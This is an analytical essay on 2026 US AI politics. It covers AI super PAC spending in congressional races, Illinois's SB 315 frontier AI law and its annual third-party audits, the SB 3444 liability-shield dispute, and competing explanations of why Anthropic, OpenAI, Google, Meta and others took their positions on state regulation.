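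Calvin also noticed that Leading the Future did not celebrate. Vlasto said only that the super PAC would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails".

Public First did not get what it wanted either. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress said its donors had hoped to elect "a vocal AI regulation champion". He also blamed Anthropic for starting the contest, saying none of it might have happened without the company's efforts to advance state laws. His association fought those laws, so he had a reason to blame Anthropic, and he left out the legislators and safety groups who started the bills. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act would have existed without Anthropic's help. More plausibly, Anthropic's support for regulation convinced other investors that they needed their own organisation.

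### Scott Wiener's election

Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, so he seems at least as natural a target as Bores. In November 2026 he ran against Connie Chan, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, for the congressional seat that Nancy Pelosi was leaving. Pelosi, who had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier, endorsed Chan. Wiener led 57 percent to 43 in the first batch of results (Gilman and Zhou, *Scott Wiener takes commanding lead over Connie Chan in S.F. congressional race*, 2026), and he won the seat (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, 2026).

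Wiener also had much more money behind him. *Scott Wiener's experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole* (Zhou and Gilman, 2026) reports that campaign filings show at least $18 million in spending on his side and $5 million on Chan's. It also attributes much of his advantage to his experience and early start.

AI groups seem to have paid for little of this. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, reviewed federal filings in late October and found that Ritchie Torres of New York was the only Democrat who had received more than $1 million from pro-AI groups. Only two candidates had received more than $1 million from groups sceptical of AI, and Wiener was not one of them. The count must have left out candidates who had already lost, because Bores received far more than $1 million.

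If Rouhandeh's count is complete for candidates still running, neither camp had spent more than $1 million supporting Wiener by then, so together they supplied at most $2 million of the $18 million. That maximum excludes personal donations from people who work in AI and spending by groups that do not report to the FEC.

Leading the Future cannot have attacked Wiener on anything like the scale of its campaign against Bores, because it spent about $10 million on the whole general election, nearly half of it in South Carolina. Wiener was probably harder to beat. He was a well-known state senator with a head start, whereas Bores began as one of several little-known candidates in a crowded primary. A fund that wants to make an example of a candidate has an incentive to choose one who will probably lose anyway, so that candidate's defeat is weak evidence of the fund's power.

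### The retreat to safe seats

The spending peaked in the New York primary. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, 42 percent of it to support or oppose Bores. They became much more cautious afterwards. In late October, Sledge compared FEC records with independent ratings of each race and found that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

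Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general election races by 26 October and still had $34 million available across its network, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which relays Sledge's analysis. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) predicted that the biggest spending would come in the autumn.

Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a campaign finance watchdog, thought the companies had underestimated how much the public despised data centres and AI products it had not asked for. More than three quarters of respondents to a September CNN poll had fears or concerns about the growth of AI. A candidate in a close race might well lose votes by accepting the industry's help.

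Another explanation is that safe seats are a good investment. A super PAC that supports a candidate who is sure to win gains a grateful member of Congress and a better record to show its donors. White's *Election results* tracks spending by crypto and AI super PACs together. On election night, White counted 88 seats where these groups had spent money in the earlier primaries. They had got the result they wanted in 80 of them, but only 72 percent of the dollars had gone to the winning side. Success rates therefore look better when every seat counts equally, no matter how cheap or easy it was to win.

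Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, the most the industry spent on any competitive race in November. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline." This spending is hard to reconcile with the 5 percent figure unless Sledge used ratings that did not class the race as contested or some of the money went into Graham's primary.

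Democrats won control of Congress, and in Fortune's tally of the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Chow concluded in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) that opposition to data centres had helped decide key races and that pro-AI super PACs had struggled to turn money into victories. Many of these Republicans would have lost in such a bad year for their party whoever paid for their advertisements. The losers also included Republicans backed by Public First, so the results do not show that voters rejected light regulation.

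AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle, according to figures Stan reports from White's tracker. Smaller totals published earlier are not necessarily wrong. In August, the same tracker showed $55.5 million spent and $107 million raised, as Jenkins (2026) reported in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*. Adding those two figures would count money twice, because, as White warns in *Tech Influence Watch*, contributions, money held by committees and spending are the same dollars at different stages.

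The filings also leave out nonprofits that spend on politics without naming their donors, and they do not always show who ultimately receives a payment. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this breaks disclosure rules.

Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million. OpenAI's president was one of its main donors, but the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

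### Did the money deter legislators?

Besides trying to win seats, the super PACs were, in Kovacevich's description, "sending a signal to other politicians" that those who regulate AI without consulting the industry will become targets, while those who support regulation can count on Public First's backing. Bores warned that the attacks would discourage other legislators from trying to regulate AI.

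The clearest evidence that super PAC spending did not deter politicians comes from those who had reason to fear it and carried on. On the night he beat Bores, Lasher promised to pursue much the same AI agenda. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia won his State Senate race the same week, after criticising AI super PACs throughout the campaign. He said he would keep working on AI policy in the Senate because "the issues and my focus won't" change. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* presented the two results as a sign that challenging the industry was not politically toxic.

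Fiefia's AI transparency bill had stalled earlier in the year because the White House, held by his own party, pressed him to drop it. The administration could apply that pressure without spending anything on advertising. Fiefia still promised more bills despite the prospect of hostile super PAC spending.

Members of Congress did not become noticeably more timid either. A month after Bores lost, sponsors from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, with annual audits and daily fines. The bill would also override state frontier laws, as Leading the Future wants, which weakens this evidence because a legislator could have supported it partly to avoid the super PAC's anger. But the group had formed to promote light regulation, and its threats did not stop the sponsors from proposing much heavier regulation.

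The main evidence that the threat of super PAC spending deterred AI regulation is that Hochul cut back the RAISE Act just as Leading the Future was starting its advertising. But she had other reasons to cut it back, and she soon made some concessions to the bill's sponsors. If the threat influenced her at all, the effect was probably small.

Successful deterrence would also be hard to detect. If a legislator reads about $8 million in attack ads and decides to work on housing instead, there is no bill to count and no public statement. The politicians who talk to reporters about AI money are mostly those who have decided to defy it. The evidence therefore rules out a general retreat from AI regulation, but some legislators may have privately decided to avoid the subject.

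Public First's spending also makes the record harder to interpret. Carson promised that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards", and in the most expensive race his side kept that promise. Bores had at least $13 million of support in a single congressional primary, so legislators who watched his race did not learn what happens when Leading the Future spends $8 million against someone without rich allies. Most state legislators who write AI bills cannot expect as much support as Bores had.

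## Illinois in 2026 and the return of mandatory audits

An incremental strategy for AI regulation means passing modest rules first and expecting that legislators can strengthen them later. The strategy got its first real test in 2026, when Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law and the first to require third-party audits. Legislators in California and New York had dropped that requirement from their own bills in 2025.

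State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, introduced an early version, *SB3312* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), in February 2026. In May she moved her proposal into SB 315, an unrelated predatory lending bill from January 2025, through an amendment that replaced the bill's entire text (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). This saved time because SB 315 had already passed the early procedural stages.

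Edly-Allen filed the new text on 11 May, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The Senate passed it 52 to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on 27 May. The Republican leaders of both chambers became co-sponsors. Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, signed the bill on 6 July and that all five votes against it came from Republicans.

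### What the audits involve

Most of SB 315 comes from the California and New York laws. The final text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same computing and $500 million revenue thresholds. It repeats New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, its maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and its rule that large developers must register with the state and pay for their own oversight. It also keeps both laws' narrow definition of a reportable theft of model weights.

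Under a new requirement, every large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor each year from 1 January 2028. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with its own safety framework and with the law's publication rules. The audit report must describe any material deviation and the reasons for it, recommend improvements, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has put senior people in charge and given them real authority.

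Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. Auditors can read unredacted documents, but the developer may require them to read on its premises without taking notes or making copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General have a right only to the redacted copy, so they must trust the auditor about the redacted parts.

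Suppose a developer's framework promises to test every new model for its ability to help build biological weapons, and in March 2028 the company skips the test. In California, outsiders might never find out unless an employee spoke up. In Illinois, the auditor could ask for the test records and would have to report the omission. The Attorney General could then seek a penalty of up to $1 million. But if the framework had never promised the test, the auditor would have no deviation to report.

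Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, which helped shape the bill, made the same point to Dougherty, saying a company could do everything in its framework and still have "a risky thing to have out in the world". The law firm Akerman compares the approach to federal securities law, because Illinois makes companies disclose information but does not decide which models are good or bad.

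The Illinois audits will start two years earlier than the ones that California's Assembly committee approved in July 2025 would have. They will cover fewer companies, because the committee set a lower revenue threshold of $100 million. Illinois also left out the California version's useful requirement that auditors point out any part of a framework too vague to judge.

Press reports have confused two details. New York's final law requires no audits, though Dougherty writes that it requires one when a company first becomes large enough. The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains, and developers must register from then. Dougherty gives the date as January 2028, which is when the requirements for safety frameworks and audits take effect.

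### The fight over liability

While Edly-Allen was working on her proposal, OpenAI backed another Illinois bill and Anthropic opposed it. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 on 4 February (PPC Land, 2026). The bill would have shielded frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. It would have protected only developers that had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly (Tolomia, 2026).

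In April, OpenAI backed SB 3444 and Anthropic publicly opposed it. Cesar Fernandez, who handles state policy for Anthropic, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic instead supported the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026), which would have required frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish plans for public safety and child protection.

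The shield would have mattered most in cases of ordinary carelessness. If a developer negligently released a model that helped someone make a nerve agent that killed 150 people, SB 3444 would have protected the company as long as it had published its reports and had not been reckless. SB 315 does not let the victims' families sue for a breach of the act itself, but it preserves all their remedies under other laws, so they could still sue for negligence.

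SB 3444 does not appear to have become law. Cunningham joined SB 315 as a chief co-sponsor on the day it passed the House. OpenAI ended up supporting a law that subjected it to audits without shielding it from liability.

### Who changed position

| | California's SB 53 in 2025 | Illinois's SB 315 in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Endorsed it | Supported it and requested amendments |
| OpenAI | Took no formal position, but asked for an exemption | Supported it |
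| TechNet | Opposed unless amended | Objected to the audits |
| Computer & Communications Industry Association | Opposed unless amended, then asked for a veto | Asked for a veto |
| Chamber of Progress | Opposed, then asked for a veto | Opposed |

OpenAI's position changed the most. In April 2026 Caitlin Niedermeyer, from its global affairs team, told an Illinois Senate committee that the federal government was best placed to lead on frontier safety, but that Illinois, California and New York could together create "a de facto national direction of travel". OpenAI testified in support of SB 315 in May. In July Lehane listed independent audits among the core elements that states should copy.

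SB 315's clause on federal rules shows how far OpenAI had moved. Illinois will let a developer comply by following federal rules or guidance, but only if these include audits and incident reporting about as strict as the state's. A voluntary testing agreement, which OpenAI had wanted California to accept in 2025, would not be enough.

Anthropic's influence on the text is easier to see than it was in California, though it still can't be traced clause by clause. Schweikert (2026) reports in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* that the May amendments followed requests from Anthropic, the Secure AI Project, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency management agency. The amendments clarified who could carry out an audit, what it should cover and how to protect confidential information, and moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028. Amodei had complained in 2024 that the role of auditors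 in SB 1047 was ambiguous, so Anthropic probably wanted at least some of these changes. But John Curran, the Senate Republican leader, had also complained in committee that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor, and he became a co-sponsor after the amendments.

Google's and Meta's positions on SB 315 are less clear. Two associations they belonged to in 2025 resisted the bill, but as in California, that is weak evidence of either company's own view. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. In a letter to Edly-Allen, the Consumer Technology Association urged Illinois to wait until California and New York had tried out their laws.

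The associations concentrated on the audits. NetChoice (2026) asked legislators to reject the bill or at least remove the audits. When that failed, its *Veto Request Letter to Gov. Pritzker on Illinois SB 315* argued that the law depends on auditing standards and certifying bodies that do not exist. CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) also focused on the audits.

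This practical objection is serious because a company that can't find a qualified auditor in 2028 could face a penalty for something outside its control, and Illinois has allowed much less time for a market to develop than California's committee did. But the auditor's main job is to compare what a company did with what it promised, which depends much less on settled science than judging whether a model is safe. TechNet complained that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". This is most likely to happen where a framework is vague, and companies write their own frameworks.

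Jeremy Kudon, executive director of the American Innovators Network, the lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, said start-ups with few or no lawyers would have to spend scarce capital on compliance. This argument was weaker because the audits apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and very few of those lack lawyers. After the bill passed, the group shifted to defending start-ups that only just clear the threshold, in a statement quoted in WTTW's *Illinois Lawmakers Pass Legislation on AI Regulation, Insurance Rates* (2026).

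### Did the earlier laws make the audits possible?

The California and New York laws made it easier to pass the parts of SB 315 that copied them. Large developers already had to publish a framework in California, so they had little reason to fight the same duty in Illinois. Even Kudon accepted the idea of "three states all following the same framework". Because most of the text had been settled elsewhere, Illinois legislators could pass the bill in just over two weeks and argue mostly about one provision.

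The earlier laws hindered the audit requirement as much as they helped it. Kudon complained that Illinois was departing from the shared framework, and CTA used the existing laws as a reason to wait. Similar arguments had persuaded Hochul in New York. A modest law elsewhere was evidently not enough to get a stronger one passed, since frontier bills in other states stalled under federal pressure in 2026 despite SB 53.

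Supporters of SB 315 gave more weight to recent events. At the signing, the House sponsor, Daniel Didech, cited an AI-assisted attack on a municipal water utility and a mass shooting that he described as inspired by AI. He also alluded to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. In committee, Wisor testified that three leading developers had reported that their own models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon.

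These events probably won some votes, but they can't explain why legislators wanted audits. SB 1047, the original RAISE Act and the July 2025 version of SB 53 had all already included them. Edly-Allen's February bill also came before Anthropic announced Mythos in April. The more serious incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models came that summer, after the May votes. Public opinion is not a good explanation either, because the RAISE Act was popular in New York but still lost its stricter provisions.

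A better explanation is that Illinois had a more willing governor than California and less resistance from developers than Bores had described in New York. The day after the House passed SB 315, Pritzker said he would sign it, and his emergency management agency had helped with the amendments. At the signing he accused Congress and the president of being unwilling to act. The associations also found it harder to call the audits unworkable when two of the companies facing them supported the bill.

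The earlier laws may have mattered most through their effect on OpenAI. Its plan to build a national standard from matching state laws made sense only after a state had passed a law that others could match. Illinois legislators estimate that the three states account for roughly 40 percent of the American AI market, so adding Illinois brought that standard closer. If Congress had overridden state laws in 2025, SB 53 would not have given OpenAI a reason to support audits in Illinois.

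Illinois, another large state, went beyond SB 53 within a year, which disproves the strongest version of the claim that SB 53 would be a ceiling. But this doesn't prove that California had to pass a weak law first. The step was also small, since Illinois added a check on promises that companies were already making and did not revive the ban on releasing dangerous models. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Schweikert that such laws could lead to stronger rules or lock in modest ones for the long term.

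Wisor wants the next step to be more outside evaluation of the models themselves, including their dangers and whether they are ready for release. OpenAI may not support that at the state level. Lehane warned in July against "policy creep" beyond the elements the three states already share and wrote that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts.

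## Why AI developers took different sides

By May 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both supported annual audits in Illinois, although they had publicly disagreed about another Illinois bill a month earlier. Their statements are weak evidence of their motives, because a company that hoped to burden its competitors and one that feared a catastrophe would both talk about safety. It is more useful to compare the rules each company supported with the rules it would support if it had a given motive.

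### The charge of regulatory capture

The best-known accusation about motive came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser. On 14 October 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Lee (2025), in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, reports that Sacks was responding to an essay in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described himself as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading.

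*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law paper, quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who defines regulatory capture as any process through which special interests affect state intervention. By that definition, every company that lobbied on SB 53 was attempting capture, including those that wanted no law at all. Sacks meant something much narrower. According to Kahn's summary in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (2026), Sacks claims that Anthropic uses fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, and that this eliminates competition from start-ups and open models.

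Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Amodei (2025) replied at greater length in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He wrote that Anthropic preferred a national standard and had supported SB 53 because Congress was too slow. He said the company had backed the exemption for firms with less than $500 million in revenue and had "proposed an early version of it". He added that damaging start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers.

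Legislators and safety groups started SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, and Clark publicly criticised the RAISE Act, so the claim that Anthropic was principally responsible for state regulation is wrong. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, was closer to the truth when he blamed safety groups for trying to set national law through California (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

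Amodei's reply has weak points too. He wrote that SB 53 applies only to the very largest companies, but smaller developers that pass the compute threshold still have to report incidents and publish basic information. His point about customers applies to start-ups that build products on Claude, but not to the few that train competing models, which are the ones a captured regulator would want to hold back.

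### Baptists and bootleggers

The idea that companies hide behind moral campaigners is much older than this dispute. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle described his work as a government economist reviewing costly regulations. He had expected industry to welcome his efforts to get rid of the rules, but found that some companies were afraid he would succeed.

Yandle's example was the laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for these laws because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers liked them because their legal competitors had to shut. The Baptists gave the laws a respectable public purpose, and officials were content because a simple rule is easy to administer. Years later, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called this a "crude theory", though other scholars had by then applied it to subjects as different as antitrust and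 trade agreements.

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, applied the "bootleggers and Baptists" comparison to AI in June 2023, before any of the state bills existed. SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes him calling the Baptists "naive ideologues" and the bootleggers "cynical operators" who usually win. He repeated the comparison on his firm's podcast, according to Fortune (2023). In the coalition behind SB 53, the safety groups, unions and children's organisations would be the Baptists and Anthropic the bootlegger.

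The comparison is flawed in an important way, because bootleggers gained from Sunday closing laws by ignoring them, whereas Anthropic has to obey SB 53. Anthropic is more like a bar that already closed on Sundays and wanted other bars to do the same. That bar would gain from the law, but mostly by recovering business it had lost by closing voluntarily. Even if the comparison were accurate, it would not show whether SB 53 is a good law, since the Baptists may be right that drinking is harmful even if bootleggers profit from the ban.

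Yandle's account describes the opponents of SB 1047 just as well. Academics and founders who cared about open research fought the bill alongside Google and Meta, which had money at stake.

### The low cost of compliance

A developer that already publishes a safety framework loses little when a law requires one. If a framework costs $5 million a year to write and maintain, SB 53 adds only the cost of some extra filings for a company that already has one, but the full amount for a company without one. Anthropic came close to making this argument when it endorsed the bill.

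This explains rather well why OpenAI, Google and Meta openly fought SB 1047 and then took no formal position on SB 53. It does not explain why only Anthropic endorsed SB 53, since Google, OpenAI and Microsoft already had similar practices and so had about as little to lose as Anthropic. Having little to lose gives a company a reason not to fight a bill, but most companies don't endorse every bill they can accept.

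A company covered by SB 53 also loses some freedom, because it can no longer quietly drop a test it has promised when a competitor gets ahead.

Support for the Illinois law is harder to explain because no state had required audits before. Latham & Watkins calls the audit requirement "a significant new obligation" in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), yet Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bill. In June 2026, Anthropic went further in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, arguing that transparency alone was "no longer sufficient" and that governments had to play a larger part. A company that only wanted its existing practices written into law would have had no reason to support requirements beyond those in SB 53.

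The explanation still holds in a weaker form, in that nearly any audit is cheap for a company of Anthropic's size. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, and a $10 million audit would come to about 0.06 percent of that. But Google and Meta could afford the same audit just as easily, and neither publicly supported the Illinois bill.

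### Raising rivals' costs

A company raises its rivals' costs when it supports a rule that is expensive for itself but hurts its competitors more, expecting to gain more from weaker competition than it spends on compliance. Fixed compliance costs can have this effect because they take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. In October 2025, Amodei said Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $7 billion. A duty costing $10 million a year would have taken 0.14 percent of that revenue, compared with 10 percent for a company with $100 million in revenue. Kahn thinks AI regulation is worth having but accepts that large companies find it easier to comply.

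SB 53's exemption removes most of this effect, so the law would have been a poor way for Anthropic to hold back start-ups. The company earning $100 million doesn't have to write a safety framework, so it saves the $10 million that Anthropic spends. In 2025 the full duties applied to about five developers. Google and Meta were far larger than Anthropic, and OpenAI was larger too, so a fixed cost burdened Anthropic more than most of the other developers that had to meet it.

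The behaviour of the other companies also counts against the theory. If SB 53 protected large developers from competition, Google and Meta should have been enthusiastic, since they had the most to protect. Instead, they stayed silent while their trade associations asked for a veto. Andreessen Horowitz did predict that the law would entrench the biggest companies, but the start-ups and founders who had campaigned against SB 1047 mostly did not campaign against SB 53.

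The theory better fits a few well-funded start-ups that may soon train very large models. When their revenue passes $500 million, they will take on all the duties at once, while Anthropic will have had years of practice.

Commercial interest explains Anthropic's requests to Washington even better. In July 2026, Amodei called for mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable open or closed model before release and for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, according to Quartz (2026). A developer can't recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so a test before release matters more to open developers than to Anthropic. Limits on distillation would protect Anthropic directly from cheaper imitations of Claude.

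Amodei would exempt less capable models built by start-ups and universities. In August he wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow frontier companies down and give smaller competitors an advantage. That is a fair description of SB 53. But an exemption based on capability protects a start-up only until its model becomes good enough to compete with Claude. This does not establish a commercial motive, since someone worried only about biological weapons would also want every capable model tested, whoever made it.

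Anthropic told investors the reverse of what Sacks alleges. In its October 2026 securities filing, it warned that the rules it advocates could increase its compliance burdens or "slow our growth relative to competitors" (quoted in Lansing 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*). This is weak evidence against his claim, because lawyers list as many risks as they can in such filings, and no company would use one to disclose a plan to hold back its competitors.

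### Open models, portfolios and European customers

A company that gives its models away has more reason to fear rules about later misuse than rules about disclosure. This fits Meta's record in California, where it attacked SB 1047 over its misuse rules and praised SB 53 once Newsom had signed it. The explanation fits Europe less well, because by 2026 Meta no longer published the weights of every new model but still had not signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

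Investors have different interests from developers. Andreessen Horowitz owns stakes in many young companies and can't know which will grow large, so differing state laws pose a small risk to its whole portfolio. SB 53 barely affected those companies, so the firm's hostility makes more sense as fear of the laws that might follow.

Investors also tended to defend the companies they had invested in. Reid Hoffman, a partner at the venture firm Greylock, called Anthropic "one of the good guys" after Sacks's attack, and Nolan notes that Greylock has invested in the company. Musk, who runs a competing developer, endorsed Sacks's answer to Hoffman in a single word. Both men had a financial interest in the dispute, though that doesn't make their views worthless.

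In Europe, one would expect developers that sell to businesses to sign the code, because their customers want documentation and some assurance that the product is lawful. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon all signed, as did Mistral, a French company that could not easily leave the European market.

Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and Meta refused. Their main business and their presence in Europe don't easily explain the split, since both earn most of their money from advertising and operate across Europe. Google also sells AI to businesses through its cloud service, which may account for part of the difference. Dependence on Europe is a better reason to comply with the AI Act than to sign the code, because the Act binds companies whether or not they sign.

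### Conviction and staff pressure

If a company's leaders believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, they should support some rules that cost the company money, and keep supporting them when doing so becomes awkward. Anthropic's history is consistent with its leaders holding this belief. Rogelberg recounts that Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in early 2021 after disagreements over safety and helped found Anthropic.

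The best evidence of conviction is Anthropic's campaign against SB 3444, an Illinois bill that would have shielded frontier developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, from liability for catastrophes. Two months later, Anthropic also asked Congress to leave developers' liability under state law intact. The low cost of compliance can't explain this, because liability for a disaster could be ruinous. Raising rivals' costs doesn't explain it well either, since every frontier developer would have lost the same protection. Anthropic may have thought its rivals were more likely to cause a disaster and so had more to lose from liability, but that is a strained commercial explanation.

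A company's convictions are a poor guide to which bills it will support, though. SB 1047 was the strictest of the California bills, and Anthropic asked legislators to weaken it and then declined to ask Newsom to sign it. Its leaders may have sincerely thought the bill was badly designed. But if conviction can explain this too, it can explain almost any position, which makes the explanation hard to test.

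Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who takes the risk of extinction seriously, found that Anthropic's securities filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. That would be more damaging in a document meant for regulators than in this one, which Anthropic addressed to prospective investors.

According to a Politico report that Lansing cites, Anthropic was also quietly promoting a federal bill in October 2026 that would let the government block a model posing an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. Lansing takes this as a sign that the company wants to keep control of regulation. It may well want that, and whoever drafts a bill chooses the threshold. But a company indifferent to the danger would have little reason to offer the government the power to block its releases.

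Employee pressure is easier to find at OpenAI, where some staff objected to the company's public messages about SB 53 or to its subpoena of Encode. Within a year OpenAI was supporting audits, but nobody has shown that the complaints contributed to this. Its decision to build a national standard out of matching state laws better explains the timing. Google employees who donated to the Public First network had no visible effect on their company's position either.

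### Reputation and relations with Washington

Supporting regulation can be good marketing. Lansing argues that endorsing SB 53 gave Anthropic something concrete to show a public that distrusts AI companies. This would explain why only one developer endorsed the bill, since a reputation as the careful company is most useful when no competitor can claim it. But if that was Anthropic's aim, it should have been annoyed when OpenAI joined it in Illinois, and there is no sign that it was.

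Marketing itself through safety advocacy put Anthropic's government business at risk. When Sacks attacked the company, it had a $200 million agreement with the Department of War and was offering Claude across the federal government for $1. A year later, it warned investors that officials might investigate it, apply rules to it selectively, or treat it worse in government contracts and visa decisions, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). By then, its disputes with Washington included a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and a court case over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. Anthropic still told investors that it expected to continue its advocacy.

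Anthropic's support for state laws does not explain all of its conflict with the Trump administration. Amodei had likened Trump to a "feudal warlord" and criticised the administration over exports of AI chips to China. Sacks denied that he was targeting the company and pointed out that the White House had approved Claude for government use. Relations weren't uniformly hostile, and Amodei had a private dinner with Trump before a meeting of AI executives in September 2026. Still, if Anthropic had cared only about its image, it could have found a way to look responsible that was less damaging to itself.

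Fear of the Trump administration does not seem to explain why the other developers kept quiet about SB 53. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had signed the EU code a few weeks earlier, while the administration was denouncing it, and OpenAI supported the Illinois bill five months after Trump's order against state AI laws.

### The price of developers' support

Other critics say nearly the opposite of Sacks, that developers support regulation only after it has become too weak to trouble them. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts about regulatory capture, which it defines as industry co-opting regulation to put private welfare ahead of the public's. The experts worried mainly that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised certain goals. They identified agenda-setting as a channel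 of industry influence in 15 of the interviews, advocacy in 13, and academic capture in 10. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) goes further and calls the companies' influence a threat to the rule of law.

Lansing applies this criticism to Anthropic, saying the company opposed SB 1047 and then endorsed the "far weaker" SB 53. This overstates the contrast, because it leaves out Anthropic's cautious support for SB 1047 after the August amendments. Anthropic did, however, endorse SB 53 without asking for the audits to be restored.

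Sacks and these critics can't easily both be right, because a law mild enough to cost large developers almost nothing can't drive start-ups out of the market. SB 53 looks much more like the law the critics describe. But their suggestion that the bill was weakened to win Anthropic's support is less convincing. Most of the cuts that match written requests match requests from the trade associations, which kept opposing the bill, and Newsom had already vetoed a stronger one.

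The criticism fits OpenAI better. After seeking an exemption from most of SB 53, it accepted audits in Illinois. Schweikert reports that legislators there were pursuing a "de facto" national standard at the urging of industry lobbyists. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that large technology companies have often turned existing rules to their advantage instead of seeking new barriers to competition. OpenAI may likewise have accepted one extra duty in the hope that the states would stop adding more. Lehane's warning against "policy creep" right after the Illinois law suggests this.

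### Which explanation fits which company

| Company | Best explanation | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Conviction, with low compliance costs making it easier to act on | Its lukewarm support for SB 1047 |
| OpenAI | A wish for one predictable set of rules | Why it supported audits so soon after backing a liability shield |
| Google | Compliance costs too low to justify a public fight | Why it signed the EU code but endorsed no state law |
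| Meta | Open models, at least until 2026 | Its refusal to sign even the safety chapter of the EU code |
| xAI | Musk's personal views | Its silence on SB 53 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | A portfolio of start-ups | The scale of its spending against laws that mostly exempt them |

A variant of the low-compliance-cost explanation fits OpenAI best. Obeying three matching laws costs little more than obeying one, so a company that reasons this way will oppose a strict bill that is the only one of its kind, but may accept a stricter one later if it expects other states to copy it. This explains most of what OpenAI did, but not its president's personal donations to a super PAC that fought a sponsor of one of those laws.

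Google is the most puzzling of the large developers because its circumstances were close to Anthropic's. It had similar safety practices and much more money, and it had accepted stricter obligations in Europe. When reporters asked Google, Meta and xAI about the Illinois bill in May 2026, none of them replied immediately, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Google may be content to let its trade associations object on its behalf.

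Commercial interests don't explain xAI's positions. Musk backed SB 1047 and xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU code, but the company took no position on SB 53 and later sued Colorado. Musk also sided with Sacks against the one developer that had endorsed SB 53. He may have changed his mind about regulation, or he may object to particular laws for reasons he hasn't given. Rivalry with Anthropic and OpenAI could also have played a part, but SB 1047 would have burdened xAI too.
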